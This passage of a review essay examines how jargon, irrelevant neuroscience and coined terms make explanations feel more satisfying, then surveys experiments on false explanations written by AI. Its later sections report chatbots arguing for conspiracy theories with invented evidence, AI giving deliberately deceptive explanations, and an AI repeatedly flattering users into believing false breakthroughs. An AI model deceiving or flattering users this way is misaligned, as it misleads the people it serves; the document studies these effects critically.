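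In Study 4, 421 new participants rated these retellings without seeing the original explanations. Retellings that kept some jargon scored 0.92 points higher for quality than those by people who had read plain text. Retellings that dropped the jargon scored 0.14 points higher, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.075). A technical term may therefore also impress the next reader if the person retelling the explanation keeps it. But people were not randomly assigned to keep the jargon, and those who could reuse it may have been better at explaining in general.

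In Study 4, Cruz and Lombrozo's main prediction was that people who read jargon would overestimate the quality of their own explanations, but people in all conditions underestimated it. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers then looked at calibration, here the correlation between people's ratings of their own explanations and others' ratings of them.

| What the writer had read and written | Correlation before writing | Correlation after writing |
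|---|---|---|
| Read plain text | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Read jargon and kept some of it | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Read jargon and dropped it | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The article calls the people who dropped the jargon "uniquely uncalibrated" before they wrote, because only their correlation was not significantly different from zero. But 0.06 is not far from 0.15, and a standard test that treats the ratings as independent gives p ≈ 0.08 for the difference. The evidence that writing an explanation improved calibration is better, since the increase was significant both for these people and for those who had read plain text.

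### When jargon puts readers off

The evidence from science communication concerns a different kind of text. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 650 American adults read three paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Each paragraph gave some context, explained how the technology worked and mentioned possible risks. One version used ten technical terms per paragraph in place of simpler wording.

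Participants who read the jargon found the text harder to process, rating its ease at 4.57 on average, compared with 5.27 for the plain version. Definitions that appeared when readers moved the mouse over a term made no significant difference to these scores. People who found the text harder also resisted its message more, saw more risk in the technologies and supported them less. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) describes another analysis of the same participants, in which readers of jargon reported less interest in science and felt less qualified to discuss it. Hillary Shulman, who led that analysis, thinks difficult words signal to people that they don't belong.

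Jargon's effect on persuasion is less certain than its effect on how easily people process a message. Bullock and colleagues' persuasion results come from mediation analysis, and they acknowledge they can't be sure that difficulty caused the resistance. In a follow-up experiment, *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) gave 393 people messages about COVID-19, flood risk or American emergency policy, with or without jargon. Jargon made the flood and policy messages harder to process, which was associated with lower credibility. It didn't make the COVID-19 messages significantly harder to process, perhaps because people were more motivated to read about the disease in spring 2020 or already knew the terms from the news.

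But when the analysis held ease constant, jargon raised credibility by 0.35 points. The difficulty it added lowered credibility by only 0.16 points for floods and 0.22 for policy. Adding these estimates suggests that jargon made the messages slightly more credible overall, by about 0.2 and 0.1 points, though the article gives no margin of error for the totals. Its conclusion that jargon reduced persuasion on the less urgent topics therefore describes only the effect of difficulty. Resistance to the messages looks similar, with almost no overall change for floods and a rise of about 0.1 points for policy.

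Cruz and Lombrozo's results help explain why these experiments found more harm than the psychologists did. The paragraphs in these experiments were already informative, so jargon had fewer gaps to fill. The jargon also replaced plain words that readers could have used, and the researchers asked about ease and persuasion rather than satisfaction. The first two differences can affect satisfaction too, since replacing plain words with jargon made minimal and complete explanations less satisfying and less comprehensible. Completeness matters most for whether jargon raises or lowers satisfaction, because jargon made circular explanations more satisfying even when it replaced plain text. The amount of jargon may also matter, since these paragraphs had ten terms in three sentences, far more than most of the circular explanations.

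Shulman has since co-written a commentary on the nine experiments, *Scientific jargon can be 'satisfying' — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025), which describes them as offering fresh insights. The findings are still not fully reconciled, because Cruz and Lombrozo measured satisfaction and comprehensibility but not resistance to persuasion or support for a technology.

Some earlier studies found that readers of simple texts become too confident in their own judgment and see less need to consult an expert, which is known as the easiness effect. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, looked for this effect among 1,192 people who read a text with varying amounts of jargon, and did not find it. Avoiding jargon also improved readers' view of the author's integrity and benevolence. A writer with a real explanation therefore seems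 to lose little by putting it plainly.

### Whether readers go on to check

A reader can be satisfied with an explanation and still want to check it. In Cruz and Lombrozo's first three experiments, participants also rated how confident they were that they could decide whether the claim was correct, and whether they would want an expert's advice first. *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2024), a conference abstract on the same experiments, lists both among the ratings that jargon worsened, however complete the explanation was. Their later article reports that jargon made people more inclined to defer to experts, but calls this arguably a benefit, because laypeople can seldom judge scientific explanations on their own.

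Starting with Study 2A, participants in some of the experiments also rated how true the explanation seemed. The article reports those ratings only in its supplement, and its main conclusions concern satisfaction and perceived gaps rather than belief. The experiments also did not track what people did with an explanation. Participants in Study 2C said whether they would share two practice posts, but this was to familiarise them with the format. Cruz and Lombrozo acknowledge that the consequences for real decisions remain largely unknown. They also expect the effect to depend on readers assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant, so a more sceptical audience might respond differently.

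People can also want advice without asking for it. The University of Florida's *Workplace jargon hurts employee morale, collaboration, study finds* describes a study in which nearly 2,000 people imagined starting a new job and getting instructions by email. Those whose email was full of jargon were less willing to ask for more information. They had to picture admitting their confusion to colleagues, which is more embarrassing than ticking a box about experts. Asking a chatbot a follow-up question should be easier than either, but none of these experiments tested that.

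Cruz and Lombrozo discuss language models only as an implication of their results. They suggest that models trained on human writing may learn the cues people respond to, and could use jargon by default because readers find it satisfying. They also worry that jargon in a model's answer might lead people to stop looking for information too early. That is plausible if satisfied readers see no gap left to ask about, but it is hard to reconcile with their finding that jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert.

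## Irrelevant mechanisms, and the difference expertise makes

A chatbot could pad its answer about the sunken loaf with a real fact, such as that gluten forms when two wheat proteins, gliadin and glutenin, link up in wet dough. This also happens in loaves that rise, so it doesn't explain why this one sank. Most experiments on this kind of padding add irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of how people think and behave. Psychologists call the resulting rise in ratings the seductive allure effect.

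On average, the effect is small. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found an effect of 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31) for people without a degree in a relevant field. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone who reads the version with neuroscience will give a higher rating than someone who reads the version without it about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experiments varied so much that the effect in a new one could plausibly be anything from a slight drop in ratings to a large rise (−0.22 to 0.72). The average may also be somewhat too high, since only one of the four unpublished studies that the meta-analysts knew of found a significant effect.

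In a meta-analysis, with eight outlying results removed, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality and perceived understanding by 0.28 standard deviations, but agreement with the material by only 0.09. The researchers noticed this difference only after seeing the data. Of the 18 experiments on agreement, 11 tested pictures of brains, which have less effect than text, and this may explain part of the difference. In mock trials, brain scans alone usually did not change the verdict. The evidence that irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation feel better is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes what people believe or do.

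### The original experiments

Deena Weisberg and four colleagues first reported the effect in 2008, in *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. They wrote a good and a bad explanation for each of 18 psychological findings, then made two versions of each explanation, one with irrelevant neuroscience and one without. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and the bad ones only restated it.

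One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know this, when only 50% do. The explanations with neuroscience began by tracing the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* explains that such material counts as irrelevant mainly because it only restates, in the language of neuroscience, what the description of the finding already contained.

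Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was on a scale from −3 to +3. The table gives 81 novices' average ratings across all the findings, with the curse of knowledge as the example.

| Type of explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good: people have trouble taking another point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad: people make more mistakes when they judge what others know | −0.73 | 0.16 |

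Adding neuroscience raised the novices' ratings of bad explanations by 0.89 points, from clearly unsatisfying to just above neutral, and barely changed their ratings of good ones. They still preferred the good explanations, but the gap shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74.

The second group, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course, rated explanations at the start and end of the course. Irrelevant neuroscience impressed them both times, so the course had not taught them to discount it. The third group, 48 experts, rated bad explanations about the same with or without neuroscience. They found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added, perhaps because they could see that it was irrelevant.

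In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues point out several flaws in the materials. The added neuroscience made the explanations longer and changed their grammar in a way that could hide a circular argument. In the plain version, the curse of knowledge happens because people make more mistakes about what others know, which restates the phenomenon where a reason should be. In the neuroscience version, the curse happens because of the frontal lobe, and the restatement comes in a separate sentence, where it is easier to miss.

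The three groups are also hard to compare. Each novice and expert saw explanations either all with neuroscience or all without it, whereas each student saw both kinds. The meta-analysis found larger effects when people could compare the two, so the design may have made the students seem more impressionable. With only 22 students and no comparison group that skipped the course, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit from it. They also ran their main tests separately for each group, and an effect that is significant in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ.

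Väth and colleagues found that average ratings also varied between the 18 findings being explained, about as much as between good and bad explanations. They had used one of these findings, the curse of knowledge, in a lecture course for biology and biochemistry students since 2008, with each student rating one version of the explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. Across 887 students, adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and raised the bad one's only from −0.04 to 0.07. The results varied from year to year, and a stable pattern emerged only after about 400 ratings, which is a reason for caution about results from groups of 22 and 48.

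### Length, jargon, pictures or the brain itself

Later experiments corrected many of these flaws and tried to find out what readers were responding to. Length was the obvious candidate. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, trimmed the explanations with neuroscience and padded the plain ones with empty psychology to vary length and neuroscience independently. The paper gives 381 participants in its methods section but 322 in its abstract. Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12, while explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without averaged 0.11. Length and neuroscience therefore had separate effects of about the same size.

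The effect did not require technical wording. In another of their experiments, some participants read about "brain scans" and others about "fMRI scans" and named regions such as the parietal lobe. Both versions averaged 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations that did not mention the brain. (The last figure came from participants in the earlier experiment, so only the comparison between the two neuroscience versions was randomised.) This result may be compatible with Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying, because they compared jargon with no jargon in explanations that had an obvious gap. If mentioning a brain scan already seems to fill the gap, naming the brain region may add little.

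Pictures of the brain add little or nothing. A well-known experiment from 2008 suggested that brain images make research more credible, but Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated it ten times with nearly 2,000 people. Combined with the original data, their results gave an average effect of 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that an image improved ratings by a nonsignificant 0.05 points when the text already contained irrelevant neuroscience.

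They then tested whether any prestigious science would have the same effect. In four experiments, 385 students read versions of the 2008 explanations in which the irrelevant sentence always came last, so it no longer interrupted the argument. One version used a sentence from social science, such as a claim that industrialisation influences how people perceive complex objects. Another used one from a natural science such as genetics or physics. The table gives neuroscience's advantage over each alternative, in points on a seven-point scale. All the differences were significant.

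| Neuroscience compared with | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 0.88 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Social science | – | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Other natural sciences | – | – | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The students admired the natural sciences far more than the social sciences, yet irrelevant natural science had only a slight advantage over social science in Experiment 3 and none in Experiment 4. Prestige therefore seems to explain little. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues conclude that people regard the brain as the engine of the mind, which makes a sentence about the brain look like a reason for behaviour. They concede that neuroscience may simply seem more relevant to psychology than physics does. The drop from 0.88 to 0.48 points came after they removed jargon and any wording that might carry explanatory power for Experiment 2. Some of the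 first result may therefore have come from information that was not wholly irrelevant, although Experiment 2 also used different students and a different layout.

Unlike the 2008 experiment, these experiments found that neuroscience improved good explanations about as much as circular ones. If jargon worked only by filling gaps, circular explanations should have benefited more, so gap-filling probably doesn't explain every effect of irrelevant neuroscience.

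### A general taste for lower-level science

An explanation is reductive if it appeals to smaller parts or more basic processes, as when chemistry explains something in biology. Many good explanations are reductive. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor suspected that people like this form so much that they accept it even when the lower-level information explains nothing. If so, adding neuroscience would make an explanation in psychology seem better for the same reason that adding chemistry would make one in biology seem better.

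The researchers ranked six sciences from most to least basic: physics, chemistry, biology, neuroscience, psychology and social science. Participants then rated explanations that either stayed within one science or added irrelevant material from the science one level below. For example, one set of explanations covered why male anole lizards bob their heads faster when another male is near, even with no females present. The good explanation was that they see the other male as a threat and bob as a sign of aggression. The bad one said only that such bobbing is common in the mating season. The lower-level versions added that aggressive behaviour goes with high levels of testosterone.

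Among 259 participants, the lower-level material raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26 on a scale from −3 to +3. But when the researchers analysed each science separately, the effect was clearly significant only in psychology and marginal in the four sciences below it. Social science explanations were rated lower with added psychology than without it (0.90 against 1.13). The lizard example is also flawed, because the bad explanation doesn't otherwise mention aggression, the real reason, and the supposedly irrelevant sentence about testosterone hints at it. Experts had confirmed that the additions explained nothing further, but a reader could still have worked out the answer from this one.

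The same researchers reported a general preference for reductive explanations in the journal *Cognition* in 2016, and Penn Almanac's *People Prefer Reductive Explanations* presented it as a finding about how readers approach complicated science. But Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues failed to reproduce it in three preregistered experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials, described in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025). They suggest that the effect is weaker than people thought and may be changing over time. *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes on Credibility* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier poster on three such experiments, also reported that neither a politicised topic nor the reader's politics made a difference.

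FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that a student replication also failed (p = 0.376). This is weaker evidence, because the students also found no significant preference for good explanations over bad ones, one of the original study's strongest results. But the three preregistered failures are enough to make a general preference for lower-level science doubtful. The effect of neuroscience on explanations of behaviour has much more support.

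### Real expertise and short courses

The 2008 results suggest that novices are most at risk and experts are safe. Väth and colleagues tested this in a preregistered online study of 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high school diploma to a postdoctoral or teaching post in neuroscience or a related field. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly at the lower levels, and the effect differed significantly between levels (p < 0.001). The published coefficients imply that the irrelevant neuroscience multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7 at the lowest level and cut them by about 40% at the highest. The effect would reach zero between a degree in natural science and a doctorate in neuroscience.

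Those figures are rough because the model assumes the six levels are evenly spaced. The scale also mixes general education with knowledge of the brain, and only 84 participants had a doctorate or more in neuroscience or a related field. The study therefore supports the claim that novices are more easily impressed than experts, but it doesn't show how much of that difference comes from knowing neuroscience rather than from general education.

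Other evidence suggests that the field of expertise matters a great deal. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate-level training in one of six sciences or in philosophy. In the meta-analysis, scientists still gave higher ratings to explanations with irrelevant material when the subject was outside their field.

Eriksson found something similar with mathematics in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). He showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two real research papers, one of which had an added sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. The equation made no sense there, but participants on average judged the research to be of higher quality when it was included. People with degrees in the humanities, social sciences and other fields showed this preference, but those with degrees in mathematics,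 science or technology did not. Participants had chosen their own fields, so training may not be the whole reason for the difference. The study also measured the apparent quality of research rather than satisfaction with an explanation. Still, a postgraduate degree was clearly not enough to stop people from being impressed by nonsense in a subject they had not studied.

Experts can also miss a circular explanation. In the online study by Väth and colleagues, people with more expertise were not detectably better at telling good explanations from restatements, and some experts gave restatements two or three points out of three. Experts did better in the 2019 study, where, according to the averages Väth and colleagues quote, they rated good explanations at 1.53 and bad ones at −0.66. That gap of 2.19 points is much wider than the 1.23 points Hopkins and colleagues found among online workers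 and undergraduates. Real expertise seems to help readers discount irrelevant material from their own field, but it is less certain how much it helps them notice that an explanation explains nothing.

A short course offers much less protection, if any. Weisberg and colleagues showed 260 people pairs of explanations, one good and one bad, and asked them to choose the more satisfying one or call them equal. Participants picked the good explanation 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. Undergraduates in psychology classes accounted for most of this drop, and they were about twice as likely as online workers to give the brain as a reason for their choice. One student who was not swayed wrote that the mention of frontal lobe areas "just states where the processing is occurring".

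Weisberg and colleagues suggest that an introductory course may make matters worse because students are just learning that the brain underlies everything they study. This is plausible, but the two groups also differed by about 20 years in average age and had different reasons for taking part. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found no difference between students taking introductory psychology and students taking a course on the biology of behaviour.

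General reasoning ability also doesn't seem to make up for a lack of training. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave students logic problems and trick questions. In three of the four experiments, students who did well on at least some of these tests were better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but almost no test score predicted resistance to irrelevant neuroscience.

None of these courses tried to teach students about the effect itself. The lecture by Väth and colleagues does, by showing students their own ratings and then explaining the trick. Väth and colleagues did not measure whether the students judged explanations better afterwards, but a short lesson on this one mistake might work where a general course does not.

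### Feeling like an expert

People also differ in how much they think they know, which is a poor guide to what they do know. The best-known example is the illusion of explanatory depth. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as a zip or a flush toilet. People lowered their ratings after trying to write step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. The drop was much smaller or absent for facts, the plots of films and procedures such as baking cookies. People seem to judge fairly well whether they can do something, but not whether they can explain why it works. A home baker who is rightly confident about making bread may therefore be overconfident about explaining why a loaf sank.

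Irrelevant neuroscience can strengthen this illusion. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) gave people a mock news article about a flawed psychological study. Adding neuroscience raised readers' ratings of their own understanding by 0.94 standard deviations, several times the average seductive allure effect. The researchers detected no effect on how convincing readers found the article, and readers were no better or worse at finding the flaw.

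People who feel knowledgeable are also more likely to claim to recognise terms that do not exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how much they knew about personal finance and how familiar they were with 15 financial terms, three of which were invented ("pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit"). The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiarity they claimed with the invented terms. This held even among people with the same score on a test of financial knowledge. The pattern also persisted when people were warned that some of the terms on a list did not exist.

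In a further experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to take an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. The easy quiz made people feel that they knew the subject, and those who took it were more likely to claim familiarity with places that did not exist. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that feeling like an expert can cause overclaiming.

Readers who have learned enough to feel confident in a subject, but not enough to know its vocabulary, may therefore be more at risk from invented terms than novices are. Novices are more easily impressed by irrelevant neuroscience than specialists are, but those who know they are novices have some protection because they have no reason to pretend to recognise a term. "Annualized credit" and "differential crumb lag" both combine real words that a reader with some knowledge of the subject has met before. A professional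 baker would probably notice that nobody in the trade talks about crumb lag, while a confident amateur might believe they had heard of it. The greater risk to such readers is an inference, because Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning tested whether people claimed to recognise terms in a list, not whether they believed explanations that relied on those terms.

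## What happens when people read false explanations written by AI

The experiments on names, jargon and irrelevant neuroscience used explanations written by people. Readers might treat a chatbot's answer differently. They may distrust it because they have heard that chatbots make things up, or trust it because a machine seems impartial, and they can ask it what a strange word means. Experiments with text written by models show that a false explanation can make a wrong answer more believable. But no published experiment seems to have separately measured the effect of an invented term in such an explanation, so the evidence for that effect still comes from the older research.

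### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Readers often can't tell when an answer is wrong, so the wording around it can affect whether they believe it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of labels meant to show how reliable a chatbot's answers are, participants rated their trust in answers before they learned which ones were correct. They could barely tell the difference, trusting correct answers only 0.084 standard deviations more than incorrect ones, so a correct answer would get a higher rating than an incorrect one about 52% of the time. Once participants knew which answers were correct, correctness affected their ratings more than anything else, so they did care about accuracy.

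*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, using maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants, in five groups of 25, had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The table's figures for wrong answers were calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates in the paper.

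| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The abstract describes one-sided arguments and full reasoning as persuasive but not informative. The evidence that they are persuasive is stronger than the evidence that they are not informative. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by 5, and with so few people in each group, a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues also write that explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but in their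 results this share was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation.

These judgments measure belief with a little money at stake, which most of the psychology studies don't do. But an explanation of a chemistry problem adds reasons, length and technical terms together, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them persuaded people.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that false explanations change beliefs. In the study, 1,192 Americans rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements were, from 1 to 5. After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their rating. Some saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.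 False verdicts increased belief in false headlines more when they came with a reason, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Doing well on a test of careful thinking did not necessarily protect people. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support the verdict.

The researchers found no significant differences in length or reading level between the honest and deceptive explanations, so difficult vocabulary is unlikely to explain why the deceptive ones did better. However, reading-level formulas mostly measure word and sentence length and would not detect a short invented term. The comparison between a verdict alone and a verdict with an explanation did not control for length or reading level.

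One of their printed examples is also wrong. It lists as true the statement that a plane's black box is black, and labels as honest an explanation that the box has a corrosion-proof aluminium paint "commonly known as matte black". Flight recorders are bright orange, as the supposedly deceptive explanation correctly states. If the experiment used the same labels, participants who moved towards the truth on this item counted as deceived. This is only one of 28 trivia statements and doesn't affect the results for headlines. But all five authors had checked the explanations independently and missed this error, in an explanation that confidently combined a real term with a false claim about what people call the paint.

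### Length, fluency and an expert manner

A technical term also makes an explanation longer and changes its style, so it matters whether length and style alone persuade readers.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Most participants did not know the subjects well. They overestimated the accuracy of the models, which were right on only 50–63% of the questions chosen for the study. In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers asked the models for explanations of three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

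This experiment also measured belief, stated as a probability. It varied the length of the explanations rather than their vocabulary, but a longer explanation has room for more technical terms as well as more reasons. An experiment on terminology therefore has to keep length constant. Otherwise, researchers may attribute an effect to the term that any extra words would have had.

Fluent language seems to make up for mistakes. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a study by its communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Because the chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, the equal ratings could mean that eloquence offset errors people noticed, or that few people noticed them. Users rated the chatbots themselves, so the ratings don't measure whether they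 believed a particular claim.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a similar result for health advice. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new health assistant, which gave them false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. People who got the more conversational version found the information more credible, even when it was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. The researchers also gave some participants a button for checking the answer. Nearly half of them clicked it, and trust fell only among those who did. Some may have clicked because they were already suspicious, so the drop may not be entirely due to checking.

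Neither study is good evidence about jargon. Eloquent and conversational text is easy to read, but technical terms made explanations harder to read, even when they made them more satisfying. A chatbot that explains a sunken loaf by "differential crumb lag" might sound more authoritative but less appealing.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested explanations closer in style to those in which a fabricated term would normally appear. They gave more than 200 people AI recommendations with explanations, some of which a model had written to defend a wrong answer as persuasively as it could. The explanations varied in type of reasoning, evidence, tone and visual format. Participants reported almost the same trust in the wrong answers as in the correct ones. Trust held up best when the explanation resembled an expert's, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning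 suited to the field. People were more vulnerable when the questions were hard or covered factual subjects such as medicine, and when they had less formal education. The education result fits the finding that novices are more easily impressed by irrelevant neuroscience.

A neutral tone did best here, while a chatty one did best in the health study. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different tasks and compared each tone with different alternatives. However, Fan and colleagues did not vary terminology separately. An explanation that sounds like an expert's will usually contain technical terms, but people may trust it because of its citations. Fan and colleagues also relied mainly on self-reported trust, which may not match how people would act.

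### Belief without sharing

The largest experiments on false AI text used whole conversations. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it.

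In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version was about as effective in both directions. This is much better evidence of changed belief than ratings of how satisfying an explanation is, because it compares each person's views before and after.

It is harder to know what changed their minds. In each conversation, the models made about 12 or 13 checkable claims that bore directly on the theory, adapted them to the person's replies, and invented some of the evidence. An automated fact-check rated about a quarter of the pro-conspiracy claims in the first experiment as false. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes refused to defend the theory.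 Yet invented evidence wasn't essential, since belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims.

Costello and colleagues argue that chatbots persuade people mainly by presenting a lot of apparent evidence, which users can't check in the middle of a conversation. A fabricated term could work as more apparent evidence, since "a well-documented effect" sounds like an established fact. But messages with more facts usually also have more technical terms, and an experiment that varies both together can't separate their effects.

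Participants' ratings of the conversation were a poor guide to how much their beliefs changed. In the first two experiments, they rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5 in the first), although both sides changed beliefs by similar amounts. In a combined analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, participants preferred the arguments against the conspiracy.

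Believing a theory more also didn't reliably make people more willing to promote it. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four leading models of the time about a conspiracy theory, then wrote a social media post about it and said how likely they were to share the post. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 argued for the theory, they raised belief by 23.2 and 20.9 points. The share of people who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 percentage points with either model, and neither increase was statistically significant. Arguments against the theory cut that share by 23.9 points. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracies and lowered belief instead.

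People may hesitate to post something that could embarrass them, even if they half believe it. Nobody is watching a baker who tries a chatbot's advice at home, so belief could have more effect on what the baker does. The researchers also measured what people intended to post, not what they posted.

A correction reversed the new beliefs. In a second conversation after the first experiment, participants were told that the model had misled them and why its claims were false. Their belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. This correction came immediately and addressed each claim, which is more help than most chatbot users get.

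### The closest test of technical terms

In an experiment for *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities*, de Jong, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used arguments written partly by a model to try to correct five myths about gig work, such as the belief that platforms pay everyone equally for the same work. They set out to include field-specific terms in these arguments because of Cruz and Lombrozo's work on jargon and satisfaction.

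The 204 participants were gig workers who believed at least one of the myths. Each wrote a defence of a myth, then read one of six types of counterargument. One was a fixed text the researchers wrote from published studies, using field-specific terms. For three other types, GPT-4o selected, rephrased or added to this material to answer what the participant had written. For the last two, GPT-4o argued without it. Agreement with the myths fell by an average of 23 points on a 100-point scale, and the drop did not differ significantly between the six types (all p > 0.43).

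This does not show that technical terms are harmless. The versions that contained them also contained expert evidence and, in some cases, references to sources, and GPT-4o may well have used technical terms in the other versions too. Each version had only about 34 readers, whose changes of opinion varied a great deal. By a rough calculation that ignores the study's statistical adjustments, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between two versions only if it was at least about 19 points, which is nearly as large as the average change in opinion. The arguments were also meant to be true, so the experiment can't show how technical terms affect belief in a false explanation.

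Other researchers have designed tests of models that assume scientific terms mislead people. *PseudoBench* (2026) scores AI-written reports from 1 to 5 on how far they misuse real scientific terms, and reserves the top two scores for reports that systematically borrow terms to make a false idea look scientific. The scoring guide describes such reports as potentially misleading to non-experts. This judgment about the text is plausible, but it doesn't measure what people believe after reading the report.

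### When the reader helps to build the theory

People in the experiments met a false explanation once or talked about it for a few minutes, but some chatbot users develop a theory over a long conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, describes a group of conversations in which the AI kept confirming users' supposed breakthroughs in physics, mathematics and computing, typically over 15 to 60 exchanges. The AI called their ideas genius or doctoral-level work without asking for proof or experiments. The users went from unsure to confidently announcing that they had solved famous problems.

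In 2025, news reports described how weeks of conversation with ChatGPT had convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had discovered a mathematical theory called "chronoarithmics". No established branch of mathematics has that name. A name may make a loose set of ideas feel like a single discovery, and it gives both sides something to refer back to. But whoever coined the name, Brooks also received weeks of encouragement, so we can't tell from his case whether he would have been less convinced without it. The conversations in *Who's in Charge?* can't settle this question either, because they have no comparison group. People who were already inclined to believe in their breakthrough may also have kept talking for longer.

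### An experiment that would separate the term from the rest

To find out what a fabricated term adds, researchers would need to keep a false explanation the same and change only the term. For example, they could use the table's explanation of the sunken loaf, which is false because the centre of a loaf cools more slowly than the crust. "Retrogradation" is a real term, but it refers to a change in starch as bread cools and goes stale, not to what the explanation describes.

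| Version | What the chatbot writes |
|---|---|
| No term | "The centre of your loaf cooled faster than the crust and shrank, which left a dip." |
| Real term, misused | "The centre of your loaf cooled faster than the crust and shrank, which bakers call retrogradation." |
| Coined term, marked as new | "The centre of your loaf cooled faster than the crust and shrank, which I'll call crumb lag." |
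| Coined term, presented as established | "The centre of your loaf cooled faster than the crust and shrank, which bakers call crumb lag." |

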